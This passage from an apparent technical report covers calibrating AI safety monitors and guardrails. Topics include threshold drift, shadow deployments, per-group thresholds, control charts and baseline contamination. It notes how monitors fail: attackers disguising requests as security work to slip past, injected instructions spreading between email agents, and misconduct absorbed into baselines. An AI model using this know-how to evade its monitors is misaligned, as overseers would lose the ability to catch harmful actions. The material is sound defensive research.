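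Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, measured the shift for an activation probe with a different purpose. Their probe runs at every position in a text and triggers a correction when the model seems about to recite memorised training data. They set its threshold so that 10% of positions in the Pile, a large public text collection, would exceed it. The actual shares were:

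| Text | Positions above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Held-out text from the Pile | 10.1% |
| UltraChat instructions | 12.7% |
| Long passages | 11.3% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 5.7% |
| Answers with many numbers | 3.8% |

These figures are shares of positions, not false alarm rates, because Zhang and colleagues had no labels for which positions involved memorisation. The 10% threshold is lenient, and the same shifts in scores would cause larger proportional changes at a stricter one. If scores are normally distributed, the change from 10% to 3.8% corresponds to a fall of about half a standard deviation, which would cut a 1% rate to 0.24%. The change from 10% to 12.7% corresponds to a much smaller rise, which would increase a 1% rate to 1.4%.

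Longer inputs caused much larger shifts in the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini. They chose the thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). One probe added up the highest values that 20 detectors found anywhere in the prompt. It flagged 1.1% of harmless short coding prompts but 82% of harmless long ones, because more tokens give each detector more chances to find a high value. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, because the average diluted the few harmful tokens. Its false alarm rate fell from 1.05% to 0.5%, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought it was the better probe.

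New tools and users probably also explain why Gao's AgentDojo monitors exceeded their limit. The operator may not notice them if they account for a small part of the traffic.

### A guardrail that fails on new templates

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, reports an extreme failure of calibration transfer. He tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents that answer email. It compares an agent's reply with the records the agent has retrieved and raises an alarm when the two are too similar. But users often ask for a quotation or a standard template, and replies to those requests resemble the records for a harmless reason.

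Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. His rule allowed at most three alarms per model. The threshold produced none, which means the four highest scores were tied. He then tested another 192 legitimate replies per model, with reworded requests and new record formats. The guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

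The replies weren't independent, which limits what can be concluded from these figures. Each set used 24 request templates with eight replies per template, so Luna's 15 alarms could all come from two templates. If the templates are independent but replies within a template may not be, the ranking argument gives a 24% chance that at least two of 24 new templates contain a reply scoring above everything in the 24 old ones. Luna's result could therefore be bad luck. Sol's 69 alarms need at least nine templates, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. In an earlier experiment where calibration and test shared the same templates, the recalibrated threshold gave no false alarms in the test.

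The guardrail also caught fewer attacks at the stricter threshold. Of 19 Luna replies that passed an instruction on to later agents, it caught 11 at the default threshold and one after recalibration. Recalibration couldn't help much because the score measures copying, and a harmless quotation can contain more copied text than a paraphrased attack.

The overall false alarm rate also depends on the mix of tasks. At the default threshold, the guardrail flagged 71% of Luna's quotations and template replies but only 2% of its other legitimate replies. Quotations and templates made up half of the test, so the overall false alarm rate was 36%. If they made up 5% of a company's email, the rate would be about 5.5%. Xiao warns that his rates aren't estimates of how often the guardrail would fail on real email.

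### Alarm rates that developers report

Published alarm rates from live systems are rare, but Anthropic has reported several for the classifiers that block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of their earlier versions for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The refusal rates on production traffic were lower:

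| System | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.1% for the second one alone | 0.036% |

In the last system, part of the difference is deliberate, because the second classifier sees only the exchanges that the first one passes on. In the other two, real traffic produced 73% and 38% of the expected refusals. So even a public collection of real conversations was only a rough guide, although the error meant fewer refusals for users, not more. Lower thresholds might also have caught more attacks within the same limit.

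The final system combines a probe on the model's activations with a separate classifier. Anthropic tested it in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic before anyone relied on its decisions. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and its false alarms only use some extra computation.

Some of the refused queries were presumably real attempts to get dangerous information, so these refusal rates are upper limits on the false alarm rates. If the system refuses 0.05% of all queries, at most 0.05% of all queries are false alarms.

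Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for Anthropic's first system. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which found that the system raised the refusal rate by that many percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. That is 19 conversations, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. A conversation can contain several queries, each of which could be refused. The improvement is probably real, but the two percentages may not be in the same unit.

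The error rates that Kramár and colleagues published for Google's Gemini probes come from test sets, some of which they built from user traffic after removing personal information. They deliberately made the test traffic differ from the validation traffic. For instance, the harmless short prompts that helped set the threshold involved no coding, while those in the test were all about coding. This makes the test a better guide to how well the probes transfer to new traffic than a random split of one dataset, but it can't replace a count of alarms in the product.

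OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sent at most one session in 10,000 to people. It is hard to tell from that rate whether the threshold is right, because a monitor with a threshold far too high would also send very few sessions. OpenAI also can't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in open-ended traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

A shadow deployment is the most direct test of the fourth premise. The company runs the monitor on live traffic without acting on its alarms, has people read the flagged cases, and counts those that aren't real attacks. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, about 200,000 benign cases yield 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% (one standard error). The company in the example would need two days to collect them. The test measures only that period's traffic, so it doesn't replace continuous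 checks for drift.

### Reweighting the baseline

If the mix of traffic has changed but each kind of case still scores as before, the company can correct the old baseline instead of collecting a new one. It gives every baseline case a weight equal to

w = (share of that kind of case in deployment) / (share of that kind in the baseline),

and sets the threshold where the weighted share of scores above it is 1%.

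Suppose the baseline has 900 file-reading actions and 100 shell commands, but customers' agents do equal amounts of each. Dividing each type's share of customer traffic by its share of the baseline gives weights of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for file reading and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for commands. Each command in the baseline then represents 0.5% of the traffic. If the highest scores all come from commands, a weighted threshold set to flag 1% of traffic has only two baseline scores above it. That makes it about as uncertain as a threshold set from 200 unweighted scores, even though the company has 1,000.

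The counting rule's confidence level no longer applies directly to the weighted threshold, and the weights usually contain errors too. If old and new traffic differ in more than their mix of categories, the company has to estimate the weights, for example with a classifier trained to distinguish baseline inputs from recent ones. An error in the weights of a few high-scoring cases can move the threshold substantially.

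Reweighting also can't supply cases that the baseline lacks, so it can't help if no baseline action used the new tool. It fails too if the same kind of case now scores differently, as happens after a model update. It would probably have worked badly for the step from Dolly to ToxicChat, because it would have relied on the few Dolly prompts that resemble what real users write. Estimating the weights already requires a sample of deployment inputs. If the company can have people label that sample, calibrating on it directly usually works better.

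### Separate thresholds for groups of cases

The company could instead set a separate threshold for each kind of case, using only baseline cases of that kind. If the false alarm rate is at most 1% in every group, it is at most 1% in any mixture of the groups. This protects against changes in the mix without estimating them, but not against changes within a group.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes more data. The counting rule requires 299 benign cases per group for a 1% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence that ten groups all stay within the limit, the company needs 528 benign cases in each, or 5,280 in total. A small group may never produce 528.

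Two settings with equal false alarm rates can also have very different detection rates. Suppose ordinary benign actions score 0 on average and harmless security work scores 1. Bad actions average 3 in both settings, and the scores for each type of action are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Security work is 10% of the traffic when the company sets its thresholds.

| | One threshold, at 2.59 | Separate thresholds, at 2.33 and 3.33 |
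|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary actions | 0.5% | 1% |
| False alarms, security work | 5.6% | 1% |
| Overall, with 10% security work | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Overall, with 30% security work | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Bad actions caught among ordinary actions | 66% | 75% |
| Bad actions caught in security work | 66% | 37% |

Separate thresholds keep the overall rate steady and treat security professionals more fairly. But an attacker who can make a request look like security work has a 63% chance of getting past the monitor, compared with 34% under the single threshold. It is therefore safer to group requests by something the attacker can't choose, such as the model version or the customer's type of contract, than by their apparent topic. Grouping by the tool an agent calls falls in between, since a manipulated agent may be able to do the same damage with a different tool.

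A new tool has no baseline, so it can't yet have its own certified threshold. The company could run the monitor on it in shadow mode until the company has collected 299 benign cases, and in the meantime restrict what the tool can do or have people approve its actions.

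## Detecting that the baseline has moved

After a shadow deployment ends, the company can detect drift by running a second chart that tracks the monitor's output over time and raises an alarm when the output shifts. But the second chart also has a baseline, and if the company estimates that baseline from limited data, estimation error may set off an alarm when nothing has drifted.

### Charting the scores or the alarms

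The company could chart the average score or the share of actions flagged. Each is better at detecting a different kind of drift. The table compares them for batches of 1,000 benign actions with normal scores and a correct 1% threshold.

| Change | Movement of the average score | Movement of the share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | 15.8 standard errors | 7.6 standard errors |
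| 2% of actions come from a new tool and score around the threshold | 1.5 standard errors | 3.1 standard errors |

The average monitor score changes noticeably when all the scores move, because it uses every one of them. A few high scores from a new tool barely change it, even if they double the number of false alarms.

A chart of the share flagged should not use the nominal 1% as its centre line. Three-sigma limits around the expected 1,000 false alarms a day run from 906 to 1,094. But if the company set the threshold from 200 baseline scores, the true daily average lies outside those limits about nine times in ten, and with 10,000 scores it still does about a third of the time. In those cases, the chart would signal within days because of the original sampling error.

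The company can instead take the centre line from the first ten days of deployment. It should first check for a mismatch between evaluation and deployment, because the new centre line will include any mismatch that already exists. A centre line estimated from ten daily counts also has a standard error of about a third of the daily standard deviation. A Shewhart chart still works fairly well with an error of that size, but a CUSUM does not.

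### How a baseline error resembles drift

Suppose the company charts independent, normal observations with a known variance of 1, such as standardised hourly averages. It estimates the mean as μ̂ from 100 baseline observations, which gives a standard error of 0.1. It then runs a one-sided CUSUM with μ̂ in place of the true mean, so each step adds Xᵢ − μ̂ − k, and the chart signals when the sum exceeds h.

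Siegmund's approximation gives the chart's ARL. Let Δ be the average step, which equals the true mean minus μ̂ minus k, and let b = h + 1.166. Then

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

or b² when Δ = 0. The same formula gives the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detect a shift, depending on the true mean.

The table compares two charts with a target ARL of 1,000. One is tuned to a shift of 1 standard deviation (k = 0.5) and the other to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations (k = 0.1).

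| | Tuned to 1 (h = 5.06) | Tuned to 0.2 (h = 14.76) |
|---|---|---|
| ARL if μ̂ is correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARL if μ̂ is one standard error too low | 440 | 250 |
| ARL if μ̂ is one standard error too high | 2,440 | 7,200 |
| Time to detect the intended shift if μ̂ is correct | 10.5 | 111 |
| Time to detect it if μ̂ is one standard error too high | 12.5 | 250 |

About one baseline in six underestimates the mean by at least one standard error, which adds at least 0.1 to every step. In the chart tuned to 0.2, an extra 0.1 cancels the 0.1 subtracted at each step, so the sum no longer tends to fall back towards zero.

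In the last column, this chart takes 250 observations on average both to raise a false alarm when μ̂ is slightly too low and to detect a real shift of 0.2 when μ̂ is slightly too high. An operator who gets an alarm after 250 observations can't tell which has happened, because the chart uses only the difference between the new observations and μ̂. A real rise of 0.1 with a correct μ̂ looks the same as no rise when μ̂ is 0.1 too low. A chart therefore cannot reliably detect shifts the size of its baseline error.

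A larger baseline helps, but slowly. With 1,000 baseline observations, an estimated mean that is one standard error too low gives an ARL of about 760 for the first chart and 600 for the second. With 10,000, the ARLs are 920 and 850. If each observation is an hourly average, collecting 10,000 takes more than a year.

*An alternative design of the two-sided CUSUM chart for monitoring the mean* (2019) extended Siegmund's formula to charts that look for both rises and falls, and concluded that avoiding low ARLs takes more baseline data than earlier work had recommended. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) had already called the amount of data needed impractically large and recommended the bootstrap correction instead.

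### Which chart suffers most

Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, compared how the same estimation errors affect a Shewhart chart, a CUSUM chart (k = 0.5) and an EWMA chart (λ = 0.1). They gave each chart the limits that would produce an ARL of 200 if the mean and standard deviation were known. They then simulated 50,000 normally distributed baselines for each of several sizes, set up all three charts from each baseline, and computed the conditional ARLs.

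The Shewhart chart's ARL varied most and the EWMA's least. With 50 single measurements, the standard deviation of the Shewhart chart's ARL was 1,362, nearly seven times the target ARL. With 100 groups of five, it was 66. Errors in the estimated mean hardly affected the Shewhart chart, which depended mainly on the estimated standard deviation. Errors in either estimate affected the CUSUM and EWMA, and errors in the mean shortened their ARLs. The CUSUM's ARL was nearly always higher than the EWMA's, even though the two perform similarly when the parameters are known. Zwetsloot and Woodall note that part of this difference may come from tuning, because an EWMA with λ = 0.1 targets slightly smaller shifts than their CUSUM.

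A smaller spread doesn't mean fewer false alarms. Diko, Chakraborti and Does (2019), in *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean*, give percentiles of the conditional ARL for a baseline of 50 groups of five and the same target of 200:

| | EWMA, λ = 0.1 | Shewhart |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 48 | 89 |
| Median | 133 | 178 |
| 95th percentile | 251 | 392 |

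The EWMA has the narrower range of ARLs, but about 85% of the EWMA charts had an ARL below the target of 200. Zwetsloot and Woodall scored charts by how close their ARL was to the target, and ranked an ARL above it as better than one below. By that measure, the CUSUM and EWMA did better than the Shewhart chart with single measurements but worse with groups of five. The lower variation in ARL is therefore not a good reason for an operator who is mainly worried about false alarms to choose an uncorrected EWMA.

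The choice of measure also explains a disagreement about how much baseline data an EWMA needs. Saleh and colleagues judged baselines by the standard deviation of the ARL and recommended more data for charts with a large λ. Diko and colleagues later looked at the low end of the ARL distribution and found that charts with a small λ need more data. To be 95% confident of an ARL no more than 20% below a target of 200, an EWMA with λ = 0.1 needed 1,000 baseline groups of five observations, while a Shewhart chart needed 560.

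They then widened the limits so that 90% of baselines would give an ARL above 200. The next table shows how this affected detection, again with 50 baseline groups. Shifts are in standard deviations of a group average, and each entry is the average detection time for a median baseline.

| Shift | EWMA, uncorrected | EWMA, corrected | Shewhart, uncorrected | Shewhart, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
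| 0.25 | 66 | 198 | 149 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 48 | 89 | 167 |
| 1 | 11 | 15 | 28 | 46 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 16 |

The correction adds little to the EWMA's detection time for shifts of 1 or more, but it triples the detection time for a shift of 0.25. That shift is less than twice the baseline mean's standard error of 0.14. For one baseline in ten, the corrected EWMA takes at least 916 groups on average to detect a shift of 0.25. A quarter of the corrected charts average 374 groups or fewer before a false alarm.

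A weaker guarantee recovers some of the lost detection speed. Diko and colleagues also tried requiring an ARL of at least 130 with 90% confidence. Only 20% of charts then had an ARL below 200, and the charts detected the smallest shift faster.

In *A head-to-head comparison of the out-of-control performance of control charts* (2020), Diko, Goedhart and Does corrected all three charts in this way, so that each met the same false alarm guarantee, and compared how quickly they detected lasting shifts. They found that the CUSUM was fastest for almost all shift sizes and estimation errors, with the EWMA not far behind. The Shewhart chart was much slower and was competitive only for very large shifts. So the CUSUM and EWMA remain the better charts for detecting drift once the operator has corrected their limits, even though estimation error in the mean harms them more.

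These comparisons all assume normally distributed data. In 2020, Does and colleagues noted that no nonparametric method yet gave this kind of guarantee for CUSUM and EWMA charts. Suspicion scores are often skewed, so averaging them over large batches is a sensible precaution.

### Tuning the chart to shifts that matter

When batches are large, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard error can respond to changes too small to need an alarm. At 100,000 actions a day, an hourly batch contains about 4,200 scores, and the standard error of its average is only 0.015 of a score's standard deviation. A shift of that size raises the number of false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 1,040.

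Woodall and Faltin argued in 2019 that control charts should detect changes of practical importance, and that practitioners should specify those changes themselves instead of measuring them in standard errors. They divide the possible values of the process mean into three regions. In the first, the process is acceptable even if its mean has moved slightly. The second is a region of indifference, where it doesn't matter whether the chart signals. In the third, the process is unacceptable and the chart should signal quickly.

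*Optimized control charts using indifference regions* works out the design. Let δ₀ be the largest acceptable shift and δ₁ the smallest unacceptable one. The CUSUM's best reference value is halfway between them,

k = (δ₀ + δ₁)/2,

and the operator sets h to give the required ARL at δ₀ instead of at zero. In one simulated example, the process mean twice moved by one standard deviation for 20 observations and returned to normal, and later moved permanently by three. Ordinary CUSUM and EWMA charts signalled for the temporary shifts. The redesigned charts ignored them and detected the permanent shift immediately.

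For an AI monitor, the company can derive the two limits from its review capacity. Suppose it can accept a false alarm rate of up to 1.5% but wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 3%. If scores are independent and normal, and the threshold originally gave a rate of 1%, the mean score has risen by δ₀ = 0.16 standard deviations when the rate is 1.5% and by δ₁ = 0.45 when it is 3%, which gives k = 0.30. If the company wants an ARL of three million actions (a month's traffic) at a shift of δ₀, Siegmund's formula gives h = 39.4. The chart then detects a shift of δ₁ after about 260 actions, or four minutes.

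This design also tolerates much more baseline error. If nothing has drifted and the company's estimate of the mean, based on only 100 scores, is off by one standard error, the ARL is still about 150 million actions, or four years. But the protection disappears if benign drift has already used up the tolerance. With a real shift of 0.16 and the same baseline error, the ARL drops from three million actions to about 8,200, or two hours. With 10,000 baseline scores, an error of one standard error lowers it only to 1.5 million. The baseline error therefore has to be small compared with the gap between δ₀ and δ₁.

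Does and colleagues expected larger reference values to reduce the effect of estimation error, but said this needed study. *Optimized control charts using indifference regions* reports mixed results. When the tolerance was a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, the ARL stayed volatile even at large tolerances, probably because an error in the estimate moves the tolerance as well as the limit. The paper recommends about 500 baseline observations for a tolerance of two standard deviations. The ARL varied less when the tolerance was fixed in the original units. A company should likewise fix its tolerance as a score or a false alarm rate, so that it doesn't change with each new estimate of the standard deviation.

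### Methods that need less knowledge of the baseline

Some newer methods do not require an estimated mean or standard deviation. *Retrain or Not Retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal test martingales, which bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a general recipe for charts with a guaranteed ARL. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only when a model's error rate has become unacceptable. Their guarantees differ:

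| Method | Limit on false alarms | What must hold for the limit to apply | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale, alarm at c | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most 1/c | Old and new cases are exchangeable | None, if it uses only scores |
| E-detector, alarm at c | ARL at least c | The data satisfy a stated condition, such as a limit on the mean | Depends on the quantity charted |
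| Risk tracking | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most δ | Independent evaluation cases, bounded losses, and a risk within the tolerance | Needed in evaluation and deployment |

A conformal test martingale ranks each new score among all the scores so far, including those from deployment, and converts the rank into a p-value. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The method starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by f(p), where f is a non-negative betting function whose average over uniform p-values is 1. As long as the cases remain exchangeable, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by Ville's inequality. This bound already accounts for random variation in the baseline sample.

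The method has to rank each new case against the earlier deployment cases as well as the baseline. If it used only the fixed baseline, the capital could grow even without drift, for the same reason that Bates and colleagues' batch test raised too many false alarms.

Suppose the scores rise by half a standard deviation after a long record of normal scores, and the betting function is f(p) = 0.65p^(−0.35), which increases the capital when p-values are small. If betting starts when the scores change, the capital reaches 100 after about 50 cases. Before the change, however, this bet loses about 8% of the capital per case. If the change comes after 1,000 ordinary cases, the capital is almost zero and needs at least 800 more cases to recover. The delay is even longer because the new scores gradually join the comparison set and stop looking unusual. Better strategies reduce this loss by betting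 less when the p-values look uniform.

Another remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as a CUSUM does. The guarantee then applies to the average run length (ARL) before a false alarm instead of the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime. For an ARL of at least 1,000, the same bet detects the shift in roughly 60 to 65 cases, regardless of when the shift happens, compared with 31 for a CUSUM with a perfectly known baseline.

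E-detectors generalise this kind of restart. Suppose the company tolerates a flagged share of up to 1.5% and wants to detect 3%. It keeps a running total. At each action it raises the total to 1 if it is lower, then doubles it if the monitor flags the action and multiplies it by 0.985 if not. When the chance of a flag is 1.5%, the multiplier averages 1, and when the chance is lower, it averages less. The total therefore grows by at most 1 per action on average, and if N is the action at which it first reaches c,

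c ≤ E[total at N] ≤ E[N].

The ARL is therefore at least c. The company has to choose the share it is prepared to accept, but it doesn't need to estimate the usual share. By the same argument, stopped at action T, the chance of a false alarm within T actions is at most T/c. If c is three million, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is at most 3.3%.

If the flagged share rises to 3%, this e-detector takes about 2,400 actions, or 35 minutes, to raise an alarm. The CUSUM of scores in the earlier example took four minutes, but it relied on normally distributed scores and a well-estimated mean. For a company that would act on the alarm the same day, avoiding those assumptions is worth the extra half hour.

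The e-detector assumes that the chance of a flag is at most 1.5% at every action, given everything that came before, and not just on average. If false alarms come in clumps, the chance that the next action is flagged is far above 1.5% in the middle of an unusual task, even if the overall share is 1%. Ten flags in a row multiply the detector's total by about 1,000. If actions within a task resemble each other, the company should therefore chart the share of tasks flagged instead of the share of actions.

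Risk tracking accounts for error in the baseline by comparing two confidence bounds. The company computes an upper bound on the risk in evaluation and a lower bound on the average risk in deployment. The lower bound has to remain valid however often the company checks it. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. For example, if a fixed threshold flagged ten of 1,000 fresh benign evaluation cases, the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 1.83%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the average deployment rate is above 2.33%. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

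If the deployment rate is 3.4% from the start, detection takes at least about 1,700 cases. It takes much longer if the rate rises later, because the method tracks a running average. After 100,000 cases at 1%, the average reaches 2.33% only after another 124,000 cases at 3.4%. The company can restart the average periodically, but then it must divide the 5% among the restarts to keep the lifetime guarantee.

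Tracking the false alarm rate takes little extra labeling, because false alarms occur only on flagged cases, which reviewers already read. When attacks are rare, almost every case is benign, so the company can approximate the rate by dividing the number of confirmed false alarms by the total number of cases. Tracking missed attacks is much harder, because someone would have to label cases that the monitor did not flag.

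Recent work tries to reduce the need for labels and to ignore harmless drift. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends risk tracking to models that adapt themselves during deployment, and replaces the labels with the model's own uncertainty. The guarantee then depends on how well that uncertainty tracks the true errors. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the cases in a conformal test martingale so that it adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for more serious ones. Its validity depends on the weights, which the company usually has to estimate.

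None of these methods can reliably detect a shift that is small compared with the error in the estimated baseline. With 100 old scores, the standard error of the baseline mean is 0.1 standard deviations, and collecting more new scores doesn't reduce it. A CUSUM that uses the estimated mean may raise a false alarm because of that error. A conformal test martingale keeps its false alarm guarantee but usually misses a real shift of that size.

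### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm from the second chart indicates that the stream has changed, but the change can come from customers or from the AI system. Suppose the monitor used to flag 1,000 actions a day and now flags 1,400. Customers may have connected a new tool that produces odd but harmless commands. The agent may have started deleting files outside its tasks after an update, or the update may have changed the model's activations so that the probe gives higher scores to the same behaviour. Limiting the ARL or the lifetime false alarm probability doesn't help separate these explanations, because the scores really change in all three cases.

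The company can use stored data to narrow down why the baseline moved. It first runs the current probe over old transcripts. If the same text now gets different scores, the probe or the activations it reads have changed. If the scores match, the company reruns the agent on a fixed set of old tasks, much as Helm and colleagues ask their agents the same questions at successive times. Higher scores on the same tasks suggest that the agent itself behaves differently. If neither test shows a change, the customers' work has probably changed. An agent that misbehaves only on live tasks would produce the same result, though, so reviewers still have to read a sample of the newly flagged actions.

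The absence of a signal on the chart is also weak evidence that the agent is behaving well. If the agent takes ten more bad actions a day and the monitor flags all of them, the daily count of flags rises from 1,000 to 1,010, an increase much smaller than the count's standard deviation of 31. Even if the increase were 31 flags a day, a CUSUM of daily counts would take about ten days to signal if it were tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation and averaged 1,000 days between false signals. A reviewer who reads the flagged actions could recognise the first bad one on the day it happens.

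## Updating the baseline while the monitor runs

When benign scores have shifted, the company needs a new baseline. It can draw one from live traffic, which is plentiful and resembles the cases the monitor will see next, but which may contain the misconduct the monitor should catch. If the company counts that misconduct as benign, the new threshold will be too lenient. If it keeps the old baseline instead, the estimation error from that sample remains, and the baseline matches current traffic less well over time.

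Unlabelled traffic makes a poor baseline because it can include the misconduct the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose the company resets its threshold every week to the value that 1% of the past week's actions exceeded. The monitor will keep flagging about 1% of actions even if misconduct gradually grows from one action in 10,000 to one in 200.

### Bad cases in the baseline

A baseline is contaminated when the cases counted as in control include bad ones. This happens in the first baseline when labellers overlook misconduct, and in later updates when the monitor misses a bad action and the company adds its score to the benign scores.

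Suppose ten of the company's 1,000 baseline actions are undetected misconduct, and they have the ten highest scores. The company picks a threshold that ten scores exceed, so the threshold is now the highest of the 990 benign scores. The average false alarm rate falls from about 1% to 0.1%. If benign scores are normally distributed and bad actions score three standard deviations higher on average, the detection rate falls from 75% to about 46%.

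For a 1% false alarm limit, the counting rule sets the threshold at the fifth largest of 1,000 scores, which would fall in the middle of the ten bad scores. A new bad action of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in a ranking with those ten, so it has a 5/11, or 45%, chance of exceeding the threshold. The monitor would therefore miss more than half of these actions, however far their scores lie above the benign ones, while staying well within its false alarm limit.

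Ten bad actions with ordinary bad scores would do less damage, because some would fall below the threshold. In general, if a share ε of a large baseline is bad, a threshold that a share α of the baseline exceeds satisfies

α = (1 − ε) × false alarm rate + ε × detection rate.

With α and ε both 1%, the threshold rises from 2.33 to about 2.67 standard deviations, and the detection rate falls to 63%. When the limit is stricter, fewer bad actions can distort the threshold. At a limit of 0.05%, one high-scoring bad action in 2,000 makes up the entire share of actions allowed above the threshold.

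### Screening the first baseline

Industrial engineers usually screen Phase I data before they fix the limits. They compute trial limits, investigate the points outside them, remove those with an assignable cause, and recompute the limits. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) includes such a step for charts that track many measurements at once. Its method first identifies likely outliers in the Phase I data, and during monitoring it adds to the baseline only observations that the chart classifies as in control.

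Does and colleagues also mention robust estimators as a remedy for outliers. Suppose 990 benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten bad actions all score 5. A threshold 2.33 sample standard deviations above the sample mean is 2.64 and has a false alarm rate of 0.42%. If the company uses the median and the interquartile range instead, the threshold is 2.37 and the rate is 0.90%, close to the intended 1%, because ten extreme values barely change the median and the quartiles. But the method assumes a normal curve to get from the middle of the scores to the tail, which can introduce model error.

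A percentile threshold depends on exactly the scores that a robust method ignores. The company might try to protect it by trimming, which means discarding the highest scores without reading the cases. If the baseline was clean, this puts the threshold too low. After discarding the top ten of 1,000 benign scores, the company sets a threshold that 1% of the remaining 990 exceed, and about 2% of benign actions will exceed it. Trimming a share t of a clean baseline changes the false alarm rate from α to

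t + α(1 − t).

At a limit of 0.05%, trimming 1% of the scores raises the rate to 1.05%, which is 21 times the limit.

A safer method is for people to read the highest-scoring cases and remove only real misconduct. This takes little work because the threshold depends on few cases. To find the fifth largest benign score, reviewers read down from the top and stop at the fifth harmless action. In the contaminated example, they read 15 of the 1,000 actions. The bad actions left below that point matter little, because the fifth largest benign score qualifies for a 1% limit as long as the sample contains at least 913 benign cases.

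Reviewers shouldn't see the scores. If high scores make them reject half of the odd but harmless actions at the top of the list, they will go about twice as far down it, and the false alarm rate will double.

### Charts that start with almost no baseline

Douglas Hawkins's self-starting CUSUM, from 1987, updates its estimates with every observation. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, describe how it works. The chart compares each new value Xₙ with the mean and standard deviation of the n − 1 values before it:

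Wₙ = (Xₙ − μ̂ₙ₋₁) / σ̂ₙ₋₁.

For normal data, Wₙ√((n − 1)/n) follows a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The chart converts each value to the standard normal value at the same percentile. While the process is in control, the converted values are independent and exactly standard normal, even though the true mean and standard deviation are unknown. An ordinary CUSUM of these values therefore has the same in-control ARL as a chart with known parameters, and it can start after a few observations.

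This result requires fresh warm-up data after every alarm. Critics had found by simulation that the ARL varies with the first few readings, so two users of the same method can get different false alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that this happens only if a user keeps reusing the same readings. If the user replaces them after each alarm, the run lengths average out to the intended value. That is correct, but the averaging takes many restarts, and a company whose chart raises a false alarm once in three years will have few of them.

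Lombard and Hawkins consider the method fully satisfactory only for normal data, and suggest rank-based charts for other data. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) is closer to a percentile threshold, because its chart updates estimated quantiles with each observation.

The exact ARL holds only while nothing has changed. After a shift, new observations pull the estimated mean toward the new level. Suppose the mean rises by half a standard deviation after 50 observations. After 50 more, the estimate has risen by a quarter of a standard deviation, so only half of the shift is still visible. A CUSUM tuned to this shift (k = 0.25) climbs by about 5 on average before it starts to fall, but the limit for an ARL of 1,000 is about 8.6, so the chart will often miss the shift altogether. If the shift came after 500 observations instead, the estimate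 would move slowly enough for the chart to detect it.

Capizzi and Zago (2022), in *Implementation of self-starting monitoring schemes based on online parameter learning*, use "window of opportunity" for the period before the chart has absorbed a shift into its baseline. Small shifts and early ones are the most likely to go undetected during this period.

### Updating with clean and contaminated data

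In *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019) measured how updating affects control charts when some of the new data are bad. They simulated 100,000 charts of each type in each of 16 scenarios. The charts started from 5 or 200 groups of five measurements and updated until about 2,000 groups had passed. Any group that didn't trigger an alarm went into the estimates. In some scenarios the operator could also find the cause of an alarm, remove all the bad groups since the shift began, and restore groups that had raised false alarms.

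These are the average in-control ARLs at the end for charts that started from five groups, with a target of 370:

| Updates | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,434 | 205 | 156 |
| Clean data | 371 | 346 | 345 |
| Rare shifts of 0.5 standard deviations, cause not found | 143 | 189 | 155 |
| Frequent shifts of 3, cause not found | 371 | 178 | 23 |
| Frequent shifts of 3, cause found | 370 | 344 | 342 |

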